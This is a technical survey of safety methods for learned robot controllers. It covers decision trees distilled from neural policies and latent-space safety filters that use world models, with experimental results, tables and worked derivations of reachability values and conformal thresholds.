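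In *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues (2020) use trees to study a network in this way. Their network, which they call the "wizard", drives a simulated taxi that collects passengers on a 10 × 10 grid. They copy it into a decision tree or a small group of voting trees, called the "magic book", and use the copy for two tasks before deployment.

One use of the copy is to look for failures. Z3 searches the journeys the copy could make for one that breaks a rule, and in the team's timing tests it needed less than half a second per journey. When the team ran the search on the network itself, Z3 could not find even a two-step journey within 20 minutes. The search on the copy found journeys in which the taxi hits a wall or circles forever without collecting anyone. Neither failure had appeared in numerous simulations.

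Each journey must still be tested on the network to see whether the network would make it too. When the team searched for journeys on which the taxi passes over the nearest passenger, the network behaved like the copy in 77% to 90% of cases. Even if the search finds no failure in the copy, the network may still fail somewhere the copy does not.

The tree's other use is in designing a new controller that obeys a rule the network never learned, such as visiting a petrol station every 30 steps. A synthesis algorithm builds a controller that must satisfy the rule whatever happens, and that scores a point each time it also takes the action the tree recommends. The best controller collected 122 passengers on average, compared with 159 for the network, which never visits the station. If the tree copied the network poorly, the controller would collect fewer passengers but still obey the rule.

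In another of their examples, safety depends on how closely the tree copies the network. They design a bus controller that must not hit a taxi, assuming the taxi behaves like the tree. If the network drives the taxi instead, the safety guarantee fails wherever the network and the tree differ.

Neither job produces a monitor that runs beside the network. The paper contrasts its controller with a shield, a safety filter that runs the network at every step and replaces forbidden actions. The team added a wall that had not been there in training. The shielded taxi got stuck because the shield could only substitute an arbitrary action each time the network proposed driving into the wall. The controller built from the copy found a way across, though this was a single demonstration.

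The copies are up to ten levels deep, and the paper describes them as far too large for a person to reason about. Their structure helps the solver even if people can't read them.

### What the inputs mean

A person can read a tree only if its inputs mean something to them. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a tree that controls a cart, which must swing a pole upright and stay near the centre of the screen. If the cart is more than 0.912 units to the right, the tree moves it left, unless the cart is already moving right and the pole is falling to the right. An engineer can compare this rule with what they know about balancing a pole.

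A world model's latent state does not give a tree comparably readable inputs. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes the latent state of DreamerV3, a version of the Dreamer agent, as a recurrent memory and a set of discrete variables. Training makes these numbers useful for prediction, but none of them has to represent the distance to a wall. A tree could test whether the fortieth number exceeds 0.3, and a solver could follow the branch, but an engineer could not judge whether the test was sensible or translate "never hit the wall" into a condition on the numbers for the solver to check.

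The encoder can also group observations that look alike but call for different actions, as *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) warns. If it gives them the same latent state, no tree placed after it can separate them.

*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision tree to choose a robot arm's next skill, such as opening a microwave, and a separate trained controller carries out the movement. The tree chooses based on the values of named concepts, such as "bread inside microwave", at the current and previous steps. To produce these values, a fixed image network turns the camera picture into 512 numbers, and a small trained layer converts those into 11 to 21 concept values between 0 and 1. The team trained this layer on images labelled by the vision-language model GPT-5.1.

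The team measured how far through a task the system got before its first wrong choice. The linear model in the table uses the same concepts as the tree, while the vision-language model chooses skills directly from the image.

| Task | Tree | Linear model | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 95% | 100% | 43% |
| Heating bread | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Preparing a cola | 95% | 87% | 20% |
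| Brewing coffee | 37% | 18% | 5% |

These are good results for a readable policy trained on five demonstrations per task, though the coffee score is low and varied widely between training runs. They provide little evidence about safety, because whenever the system chose the wrong skill, the team recorded the error and had the robot carry out the right one, so nobody saw the consequences of a mistake. Each method had ten test runs per task, or five for coffee.

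In the bread task, the tree chose to open the microwave when it should have closed it. The bread was already inside, but the concept layer gave "bread inside microwave" a value of 0.555, just under the tree's threshold of 0.578. When the team set the value to 1, the tree chose correctly, without retraining. Because the tree is readable, a person can trace the error to this one number within minutes, which would be very difficult in an ordinary network.

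The tree's logic was fine, though. It chose the wrong skill because of an error in the concept layer, and a proof about the tree would not have revealed that error. The fix depended on someone who could see where the bread was, which isn't possible when a robot works alone.

Concept names can also become unreliable. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its concept predictors before its readable policies. Wen and colleagues keep that order but add a second objective to the concept training. This objective rewards values that help predict the right skill. Giving it more weight raised the coffee score from 44% to 80% in a separate comparison that allowed deeper trees, but a heavy weight cut the cola score from 95% to about 75%. Wen and colleagues suggest that too much weight distorts the concepts. If so, a value labelled "funnel above pot" may partly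 encode something else that predicts the next skill, and the label would mislead anyone reading the tree.

### Small enough to read

Even a tree with meaningful inputs can be too large to follow. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) prune trees of up to 1,024 leaves distilled from neural policies. Their most successful method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least-visited nodes and runs the policy again. If the reward has fallen too far, it restores the nodes and tries a smaller batch.

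The final step shrank the cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance. For a simulated lunar lander, a tree with 32 leaves scored 206 on average, compared with 237 for the full tree, and individual landings varied by around 100 points. For two simulated running robots, performance dropped earlier, during distillation, and the full trees scored only about half as much as the original networks.

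Pruning by visits can remove a branch that handles an emergency, because such a branch may hardly ever run. The paper acknowledges that some rarely visited nodes are crucial to the reward, but its method protects an emergency branch only if the emergency occurs during the test runs. If no test run includes a child stepping into the road, removing the branch that brakes for the child does not lower the reward in those runs. VIPER's weights instead favour rare states where a mistake would greatly reduce the reward, but VIPER also has to encounter those states first.

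A tree with fewer leaves may not be easier to understand. Ringer and Tokic say that a larger tree with clear attributes may be more readable than a smaller one, but they did no user study. In a study by Paleja and colleagues, 34 participants rated the team's driving trees as easier to simulate, quicker to validate and more interpretable than neural networks. For safety, it would be more useful to hide a dangerous branch in a tree and count how many readers find it.

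### Readable policies trained in learned models

The safety and stability proofs in the work on VIPER relied on hand-written equations. Many machines have no such equations, and a learned world model is the obvious substitute. But a proof that uses a learned model covers only the world as the model predicts it. If a braking proof used a model trained only on dry roads, the car could still hit an obstacle on a wet road, even though the proof contained no logical error.

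An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, show which guarantees need a model. They learn a model of how a building's temperature changes and use it with an optimiser to find good thermostat settings. They then fit a decision tree to the optimiser's most frequent choices. The tree's inputs include room temperature, outdoor temperature and the number of people present.

The team checks two rules on the tree alone. If a room is too warm, the tree must choose a setting below the current temperature, and if the room is too cold, a setting above it. These checks cover every possible input and need no predictions, so the rules would hold even if the building model were wrong. They don't guarantee that the heating works. The team can only estimate the probability that a comfortable room will stay comfortable, because that estimate relies on predicted temperatures.

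The tree also saved 68.4% more energy than an existing controller that searched a learned model at run time. That controller was erratic and, in identical conditions, could choose either 15°C or 22°C, each with a probability above 10%.

A readable policy may also be less able to exploit a model's mistakes. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) offer a direct comparison in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*. They trained neural world models on recorded data, then used those models to evolve short formulas as policies, keeping and recombining the formulas that earned the most reward. One formula gets an underpowered car up a hill by pushing it in whichever direction it is already moving.

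Hein and colleagues also trained neural policies in the same world models. On the cart-pole, the neural policy did slightly better than the formulas when both were tested in the world model, but formulas above a modest length typically beat it on the benchmark's true dynamics. The same happened on a simulated industrial plant. They conclude that the neural policy had learned to exploit inaccuracies in the world model, which a short formula has less freedom to do. This advantage comes from the formulas' simplicity and doesn't depend on anyone reading them.

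Formulas trained to imitate the neural policy did worse, and on the industrial plant they failed completely. They learned only from states that the neural policy had visited, without DAgger's correction, so these results are not evidence against VIPER.

The group's earlier *Particle Swarm Optimization for Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2016) used world models in the same way to tune "fuzzy" rules, which blend several if-then statements instead of switching between them. One result comes from real hardware. In *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hein, Limmer and Runkler learned a formula from data recorded while people operated a physical cart-pole, and the formula balanced the pole at the first attempt.

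All these policies take measured quantities as input. There appears to be no published test of a decision tree that chooses actions from the latent state of a modern world model such as Dreamer's. The closest cases are the thermostat tree, which comes from a learned model that predicts a named temperature rather than a latent state, and the robot arm's tree, which works from camera images but involves no world model. Any claim that a readable head would make a latent world model safer is therefore an extrapolation.

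Another option is to make the world model itself readable. *Model-based Policy Optimization using Symbolic World Model* (Gorodetskiy, Mironov and Panov, 2024) uses a neural network to write formulas that predict how a machine will move. The network recovered the exact equation for a pendulum, but only after training on pendulum data. An engineer can compare such a formula with known physics before relying on a proof that uses it. However, the method replaces the image encoder with hand-written functions and can't yet handle a robot arm with seven joints.

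## A latent safety filter on a robot arm

If a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets by its closed end, the sweets fall out. Nobody has an equation for this spill, because it depends on how the bag folds and where the sweets lie inside it, which the cameras can't see. Engineers therefore can't supply either the model of the motion or the description of the recoverable set that a Simplex decision module needs.

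In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learn both from camera images. Their latent safety filter works in a world model's latent space and rejects any action that it predicts would make failure unavoidable.

The method comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that finds the states from which a machine can still avoid failure if it acts as well as possible. Even in the paper's simplest simulation, the latent state has 544 numbers, far too many for an exact solution, so the team approximates the solution with neural networks and gives up the formal guarantee.

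### Building the filter

1. Train the world model. Its encoder produces the latent state *z*, and its predictor gives the next state *z′* after an action *a*. For the real arm, the team recorded 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. It needed the spills because the filter can prevent only outcomes that the world model can predict.
2. Train a failure classifier *l*(*z*), whose score is positive if no failure is visible and negative if one is. A person marked the first frame of each recording with sweets on the table, which took about two and a half hours in total. The training penalty is max(0, *δ* − *l*(*z*)) for a safe image and max(0, *δ* + *l*(*z*)) for a failure, where *δ* is a positive constant. It disappears once safe images score above *δ* and failures below −*δ*.
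3. Solve the safety Bellman equation, *V*(*z*) = min{*l*(*z*), maxₐ E[*V*(*z′*)]}. *V*(*z*) is the safety value of state *z*, maxₐ picks the best available action, and E is the average over the next states that the world model considers possible.
4. At run time, predict the state *z′* that would follow the proposed action. If *V*(*z′*) is above a threshold *ε*, the robot executes the proposal. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The team set *ε* to 0.4 in a simulation with blocks and 0.3 on the real arm. In theory zero would do, but a margin allows for errors and delays.

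If the predictions are certain and the robot always takes the safest action, *V*(*z*) is the lowest classifier score it will meet from *z* onwards. A negative value means failure is unavoidable, so the states with a value of zero or more form a recoverable set. Training produces the backup and aims for the best one possible, whereas in Simplex engineers supply it.

The training uses reinforcement learning. A critic network estimates *V*, and an actor network learns to choose the action with the highest value. The actor becomes the backup policy, so nobody has to demonstrate a recovery. All the training takes place inside the world model, so it causes no real spills. In the car simulation, each imagined sequence starts from a recorded image and stops after 25 steps, before the predictions drift too far from anything in the data.

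### A three-state example

Suppose the world contains only three states and the arm can either hold still or lift.

| State | *l*(*z*) | Next state if the arm holds still | Next state if the arm lifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bag flat on the table | 0.8 | A | B |
| B: bag tilted, sweets sliding | 0.5 | C | C |
| C: sweets on the table | −1 | C | C |

To find *V*, start with *V* = *l* and apply the equation to every state until nothing changes.

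- Round 1: *V*(C) = min{−1, −1} = −1. *V*(B) = min{0.5, max(−1, −1)} = −1. *V*(A) = min{0.8, max(0.8, 0.5)} = 0.8.
- Round 2: *V*(A) = min{0.8, max(0.8, −1)} = 0.8. The other two values also stay the same, so the calculation is complete.

In state B the classifier still gives 0.5, because nothing has spilled yet, but *V* is −1 because both actions lead to a spill. If the arm is in state A and the proposal is to lift, the filter computes a predicted value of −1, rejects the lift, and holds the arm still. With a threshold of 0.3, a filter that used only the classifier would accept the lift, after which it could no longer prevent the spill.

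The equation's flaw is that it can have more than one solution. In this example, *V*(A) = 0 also satisfies it, since min{0.8, max(0, −1)} = 0, and so does any other number between −1 and 0.8. The team therefore solves *V*(*z*) = (1 − *γ*)*l*(*z*) + *γ* min{*l*(*z*), maxₐ E[*V*(*z′*)]}, with *γ* set to 0.9999. This leaves 0.8 as the only solution for state A and changes *V*(B) by less than 0.001.

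### Tests in simulation

In the first test, a car moving at constant speed must steer around a circular obstacle. This problem is small enough to solve exactly on a grid, so the team had correct answers to compare with. The team trained one filter on camera images and the car's heading, and another on the car's true position, heading and equations of motion. The image-based filter had an F1 score of 0.984, and the true-state filter had 0.987. The F1 score combines two kinds of error into one number with a maximum of 1.

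Despite these similar scores, the image-based filter was more cautious than the true-state filter. It judged about 1.4% of the unsafe states safe, compared with 5% for the true-state filter, and 2.7% of the safe states unsafe, compared with 1.0%.

The team tested the backup policies separately, from 250 starting states in which the exact solution can avoid the obstacle. The image-based backup succeeded from 240 of these states and the true-state backup from 246. A correct output from the monitor would not have prevented the image-based backup's ten failures.

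The second test is harder to describe with equations. A simulated arm must lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm may touch, push and tilt the red blocks, but it must not knock either over. The proposal model was a Dreamer policy whose training already included a penalty for toppled blocks.

Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, an existing method whose critic estimates the risk that an action will eventually lead to failure. SQRL rejects an action when the estimated risk exceeds a limit. Each row covers 50 runs.

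| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The filter reduced the number of runs with a toppled block from 18 to 10. That is still one run in five, which would be far too many if the blocks were glasses. SQRL with the stricter limit had 11 such runs, but only by preventing the arm from finishing most of its runs. The paper reports just one threshold for its own filter on this task, so that filter may also be sensitive to the choice.

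In one recorded failure, the classifier flagged only the last frame, at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The safety value *V* turned negative earlier, at step 14, as the blocks began to tip. Even that was too late to stop them from falling, so the filter has to act on the predicted next state.

### The open bag of sweets

For the real arm, the team trained two diffusion policies, networks that produce a movement by gradually refining random noise. The strong policy learned from 100 careful demonstrations. The weak one learned from 100 in which the operator lifted the bag by its closed end. The team had sealed the bag's opening from the inside, so nothing fell out and the policy never learned that this grip was dangerous.

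The weak policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs on its own and in 4 of 15 with the filter, a reduction of 63.6%. The paper gives the two rates as 73.4% and 26.4%, which match these counts apart from small rounding errors. Three of the four remaining spills were a single sweet, and the worst was 24% of the bag. Without the filter, the arm often spilled about 85% of the bag. The proposal model was the same in both conditions, so this is evidence about the filter itself, although 15 runs is a small number.

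The strong policy spilled one sweet in its 15 runs, both with and without the filter. This suggests that the filter rarely interferes with a good policy. However, the team counted only runs in which the arm had grasped the bag, so the figures would leave out any run in which a false refusal made the arm miss the bag.

The filter also worked when a person controlled the arm. It blocked a sharp upward pull on the bag's closed end and slowed sideways movements, but it didn't intervene when the operator lifted the bag by its open end.

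### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

For the weak policy, the paper reports how much the arm spilled but not how often it went on to lift the bag. This omission matters because an arm can avoid spills without lifting the bag. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) later ran each method 60 times on the same task, 20 from each of three starting positions. A switching filter prevented every spill, but the arm never lifted the bag in 62% of its runs.

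Their alternative, LatentCBF, corrects the proposal as little as possible. It judges actions with a control barrier function, a measure of safety that an action may reduce only gradually. In its simplest form, the condition is *V*(*z′*) ≥ *αV*(*z*), with *α* between 0 and 1. If *α* is 0.9 and the current value is 0.5, the next value must be at least 0.45. The robot may approach danger, but only in smaller and smaller steps. LatentCBF subtracts a small margin from both values before comparing them.

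The original filter's *V* doesn't suit this rule because its classifier jumps from safe to failed. *V* then stays almost flat until the last moment, and nearly all candidate actions look equally safe. LatentCBF adds a training penalty that makes the score change gradually between safe and failed examples, without extra labels. In a car simulation, this cut the largest one-step jump in the score by 86%. The average correction was 45% smaller than with a switching filter, and no car crashed in 100 runs with either method.

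The original critic also learns mostly from the backup's cautious movements, so its estimates for ordinary task movements are inaccurate. LatentCBF trains the critic on equal amounts of both kinds of movement. In a test that replayed an unsafe lift, a version trained without this mixture moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials.

The critic scores each candidate action directly, without running the world model for each one, so it can compare 7,600 candidates in about 10 milliseconds. Running the world model for every candidate took 115 milliseconds with 30 candidates and exhausted the graphics card's memory with 50.

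| Method on the real arm | Spilled | Never lifted the bag | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the smoother classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

LatentCBF doubled the success rate, but only with the smoother classifier (third row). With no spills in 60 runs, the true spill rate could still be up to about 5%. All the remaining stalls came from one starting position, where the filter's corrections sometimes pushed the arm into situations that its proposal model had not learned to handle. Even a gentle filter therefore relies on the proposal model to resume the task after a correction.

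### Constraints set by an image

The filters for the bag are trained to prevent only one kind of failure, and engineers would have to retrain them to add another. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user define the failure at run time with a picture. In one example, an arm sweeps chocolates across a table. A picture of chocolates in one corner makes that corner off limits for them, and a different picture moves the forbidden area.

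AnySafe encodes the forbidden image as a latent state *z*꜀ and replaces the classifier score with a measure of how much the current state differs from *z*꜀. A state counts as a failure if its similarity to *z*꜀ exceeds a threshold calibrated on labelled examples. During training, any image in the world model's dataset can serve as the forbidden one, so one critic and one backup policy learn to handle many constraints.

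Raw latent states were a poor basis for this comparison because two images can resemble each other in ways unrelated to the constraint. AnySafe therefore adds a network trained to extract the relevant features, such as the positions of objects. In a car simulation, it classified 48% of the unsafe states as safe without this network and 8.2% with it.

A filter trained for one fixed constraint classified 4.1% of unsafe states as safe, half AnySafe's rate, though their F1 scores were close (0.980 and 0.971). AnySafe's backup policy did slightly better, remaining safe for 92.4% of starting states, compared with 90.8% for the fixed-constraint filter's policy.

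On the real arm, the team replayed 30 recorded sweeps, each with its own forbidden area. The chocolates came too close to that area in fewer than 2% of the recorded states. A set of three fixed filters did worse and could not recognise a forbidden area that lay between two they had learned.

AnySafe works only with constraints that resemble images from the world model's training, and the additional network needs detailed labels. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) extends the idea by letting the user state the constraint in words.

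### Unfamiliar bags and missing actions

All these filters depend on the world model's predictions, which become less reliable as the situation departs from the training data. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy tested this by replaying a recorded unsafe lift with other bags. Their filter had learned only from red bags of Skittles on a wooden table. It also prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from a red one on a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, although it began to intervene before the Classic bag spilled.

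M&M's bags are stiffer and more papery than Skittles bags. The team suspects that the image encoder, which other researchers had trained on a very large collection of pictures, represented the two kinds of bag as similar, but the predictor had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. If so, the filter predicted the wrong motion for the M&M's bags.

A gap in the training data can also make a filter too cautious. In the car simulation, the team trained a world model on data in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter classified states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape. This follows from the Bellman equation, which bases *V* on the best available action. Omitting ways to escape from the world model can only lower *V*, which leads to false refusals, while omitting a hazard may make *V* too high, which leads to missed hazards.

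### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of a missed hazard. A simulated car must avoid a purple rectangle that no car entered in the training data. When the world model simulates the car driving into the rectangle, it predicts that the car will suddenly appear somewhere else, safe. Researchers call such a plausible-looking but false prediction a hallucination.

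The same thing can happen in the three-state example. Suppose the world model's training data has no examples of sweets sliding out of a bag, and the model predicts that state B leads back to state A. Then *V*(B) = min{0.5, 0.8} = 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.3, so the filter accepts the lift.

Checking the predicted state would not reveal a problem, because a bag lying flat on the table is a familiar state. The team's filter, UNISafe, instead measures how well the world model has learned the step from one state to the next. It trains several networks to predict this step and compares their predictions. If every network predicts the same spread of outcomes, the result may just be random. If each network assigns a high probability to a different outcome, the training data probably contained too few similar examples.

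UNISafe calculates this disagreement, *u*, as the uncertainty of the combined prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual networks. It then replaces the classifier score with min{*l*(*z*), *κ*(*c* − *u*)}, where *κ* is a positive constant and *c* is a limit that the team calibrates on held-out recordings. Any step with *u* above *c* counts as a failure, and training solves the same Bellman equation as before. In the example, the false return from B to A would receive a negative score, so *V*(B) would become negative again and the filter would refuse the lift.

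In a simulation where the training data contained no failures, UNISafe detected 95% of the unsafe states. A version that examined only the predicted state detected 56%. The limit needs careful calibration, since raising it by 0.3 cut UNISafe's detection rate to 43%.

The team then had a simulated arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three without letting the top one fall. The results cover 1,000 starting positions.

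| Method | Succeeded | Failed | Did not finish | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting chance as unfamiliarity | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the original filter, but it replaced about five times as many actions. The paper doesn't report how many of the replaced actions were unsafe. The last row shows why the filter should separate uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to chance. Without that step, failures fell by only two more percentage points, while unfinished runs more than tripled.

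Some failures still happen by chance. A movement might leave the bag in state A nine times out of ten and take it to state B the tenth time. Its average value would be 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62, well above the threshold, even though one attempt in ten ends in a spill. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this by training the filter against the worst next state that is still plausible. On a real arm, this reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

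### When every network agrees and is wrong

Disagreement between networks reveals only some errors. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) built a car simulation with a slippery area in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast as it did in training. UNISafe's networks had all learned from data in which the car never slipped, so they made the same wrong prediction, and their disagreement stayed low until the car crashed. This was a common-mode failure in a monitor meant to detect the world model's mistakes.

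Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures, at every step, the distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new observation. Recent distances determine a radius around the next prediction, up to a fixed maximum. The filter searches within that radius for the state with the lowest *V* and bases its decision on that value. If *V* is 0.4 at the predicted state but 0.1 at another state within the radius, the filter uses 0.1. In the slippery area, the distances rose sharply, the radius grew, and the backup steered away in time.

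They also tested the method on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The 480 runs replayed recorded successes and failures under four filters and three conditions:

- Under normal conditions, all four filters rescued many of the recorded failures.
- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the new filter and UNISafe continued to work well, while the original latent filter and a fourth method, ACoFi, mostly failed.
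- When the world model received images that were ten steps old, or about two-thirds of a second, the best of the other filters made only half as many rescues as the new one.

Replays favour UNISafe in one respect, because the recorded actions continue whatever the filter does. In a closed-loop test with a simulated arm, UNISafe had the fewest failures under changed conditions but often stalled. The new filter had more failures under those conditions but finished the task more often.

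The method takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 18 for the original filter. That still fits within the roughly 67 milliseconds available to an arm that acts 15 times a second. A more serious limitation is that the filter becomes more cautious only after it observes an error, so it may react too late if the first error is the harmful one. It also relies on the encoder, and *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can distinguish only what the encoder keeps.

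### Hallucination as a gap in the data

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that hallucinations come mainly from gaps in the training data. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated tasks and kept ten more tasks for later tests. The full dataset contains 427 hours of video. They describe three kinds of hallucination:

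- The encoder misrepresents the current scene. Given an unfamiliar maze, for example, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but add the walls of a maze from the training data.
- The predictor ignores the action and produces much the same future whatever the robot does.
- A longer prediction drifts into impossible events, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point.

The first two would be especially harmful to a latent safety filter. The first would make it protect the robot from the wrong walls, and the second would leave it unable to tell a safe action from a dangerous one.

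Hansen and Wang found three warning signals that need no labels or additional training. The first converts a predicted latent state into an image, encodes the image again and measures how much the state has changed. The second measures how unsteady the prediction is while the model refines it, and the third compares predictions that start from different random noise. Across 9,000 recorded sequences held out from training, each signal's correlation with prediction quality had a magnitude of about 0.8. *MEND* (2026) tries to correct the suspicious parts of a predicted state while leaving the rest unchanged.

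The argument about data gaps doesn't cover cases like the slippery car. Hansen and Wang tested their signals in simulators whose physics stayed the same. If a floor becomes slippery after training, the model may have plenty of data about that spot and still be wrong, and signals that come only from the model may not reveal the error. A robot probably needs one check for places the model doesn't know and another for places that have changed.

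When missing data is the problem, more data can help, but the choice of data matters. Hansen and Wang collected 50 new trajectories for each of the ten unseen tasks, retrained the model, and measured a planner's performance with it on a scale from 0 to 1. Without new data, the planner scored 0.276. Data from random actions lowered the score to 0.228, while trajectories chosen because the model seemed likely to hallucinate on them raised it to 0.325. Data from expert policies or from people raised it to 0.362.

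These results come entirely from simulation, where a failed attempt does no physical damage. On a real arm, the same strategy would, by design, send the robot to places where its world model, and any filter that depends on it, is least reliable.

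## The maze test: hazards that the world model's state leaves out

A latent safety filter can fail even when its world model predicts well, because a latent state can be easy to predict and still omit a hazard. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tests this in a small simulation. A planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze towards a goal, and each episode adds one block somewhere in the maze. The system measures the ball's position and velocity directly, but only the camera shows the block.

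The planner proposes an action of five pushes, and a filter either accepts the action or brakes the ball. The team labels an action hazardous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or during the braking that would follow. A safe action therefore leaves the ball in the recoverable set. In all 2,500 cases the team checked, braking brought the ball to rest without later contact.

### One latent state, one verdict

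Two scenes can have the same ball position and velocity, and the planner can propose the same push to the right in both, even though the block is in different places. The push is hazardous if the block is just to the right of the ball, but not if it is around the corner.

Let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be the two observations, *E* the encoder and *u* the push. A filter that reads the latent state *z* is a function *r*(*z*, *u*) that returns "accept" or "refuse". If *E*(*y*₁) = *E*(*y*₂), then *r*(*E*(*y*₁), *u*) = *r*(*E*(*y*₂), *u*) for any *r*, so the filter must either miss the hazard in one scene or wrongly refuse the push in the other. Training the filter better cannot help, because the two scenes give it identical inputs. The same is true of a safety value, a barrier function or a monitor of prediction errors if it reads only latent states and actions.

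The team created 600 such pairs. In the planner's latent space, the distance between the two scenes in a pair was typically about 0.001% of the distance between scenes from different pairs. The filter gave the same result for both scenes in every pair. It refused both in 484 pairs and accepted both in the other 116, resulting in 484 false refusals and 116 missed hazards.

The block was visible in the images, so the loss happened in the encoder. A second encoder could recover the block from the same images, but this would not work for anything the camera did not record.

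### Why training can drop the block

The maze's world model follows a design from *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026). A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to predict the next latent state instead of the next image. This is efficient, but the encoder can make prediction easier by leaving information out of the latent state.

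Toso and colleagues prove that training of this kind can reach its lowest possible loss while the encoder discards every direction in which an unstable machine drifts away from balance. A simple feedback controller they designed from such a model never balanced a simulated pole. When they added a second training task, inferring the robot's actions from the latent states before and after them, the controller balanced the pole in every trial.

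In a linear system, an encoder that performs the second task perfectly must keep everything that the actions can move within the prediction horizon. No push moves the block, so the task doesn't require the encoder to keep it. This probably explains why the block disappeared from the planner's latent state, although the proof doesn't cover the maze, where hitting the block changes the ball's path.

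### Overlap and the lower bound on false refusals

Latent states are continuous, so two recorded moments almost never have identical ones. The team therefore groups similar latent states into 100 clusters and similar actions into nine bins. Each combination of a cluster and a bin is a cell. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazardous transition.

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazardous transitions |
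|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 8 |

In this example, 40 of the 100 safe transitions are in cells B and C, so the overlap is 40%.

The overlap is the lowest possible rate of false refusals for a filter that gives one verdict per cell and misses no hazard in the data. To prove this, let cell *j* contain *a*ⱼ safe and *b*ⱼ hazardous transitions.

1. A filter that misses no hazard must refuse every cell with *b*ⱼ ≥ 1, since accepting the cell would accept its hazards.
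2. It therefore refuses all the safe transitions in those cells, which number Σ*a*ⱼ over the cells with *b*ⱼ ≥ 1.
3. Dividing by the total number of safe transitions gives the overlap, so the false-refusal rate cannot be lower.
4. A filter that refuses exactly these cells and no others has a false-refusal rate equal to the overlap, so the bound cannot be improved.

If an engineer can tolerate some missed hazards, the filter can accept cell B, which cuts false refusals from 40% to 10% but misses 2 of the 10 hazards. If a better encoder separated B's two hazards from all but three of B's safe transitions, the overlap would fall to 13% and the filter would still catch all 10 hazards.

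The overlap depends on the size of the cells. It would be 100% if one cell held every transition and zero if each transition had its own cell. The maze data has 96,000 training transitions in 900 cells, about 107 per cell, and a single hazard is enough to make a cell count toward the overlap. The figure is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but it doesn't predict how often a finished filter will refuse safe actions. The team's filters use a trained classifier, which can separate safe and hazardous actions within a cell.

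### Setting the threshold from 598 hazards

The classifier gives each proposed action a hazard score, and the filter blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. Conformal calibration, a statistical method for turning scores into error guarantees, sets this threshold using hazards held out from training.

1. The team chooses the share of hazards that the filter may accept, here 2%.
2. It sets aside 600 episodes of random actions. Of these, 598 contain a hazard that begins in a recoverable state, and the team draws one from each.
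3. It calculates 0.02 × (598 + 1) = 11.98 and rounds down to 11.
4. The threshold is the 11th smallest of the 598 scores.

If a new hazard comes from the same distribution as the other 598, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts the hazard only if its score is below the threshold, which puts it in one of the lowest 11 places. The probability that the filter accepts it is therefore at most 11/599, or 1.84%.

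This argument does not depend on the quality of the classifier. A classifier that produced random scores would have the same guarantee, but it would refuse about 98% of safe actions. Calibration limits missed hazards, and the quality of the latent state and classifier determines the rate of false refusals.

### What the 2% averages over

The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well as new hazards, so the 598 hazards a team happens to collect may give a threshold that is too high or too low. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the exact distribution of the resulting error rate when scores have no ties. For 598 hazards and a 2% level, the true miss rate would usually lie between about 1% and 3%, and roughly a third of calibration sets would give a filter that misses more than 2% of hazards.

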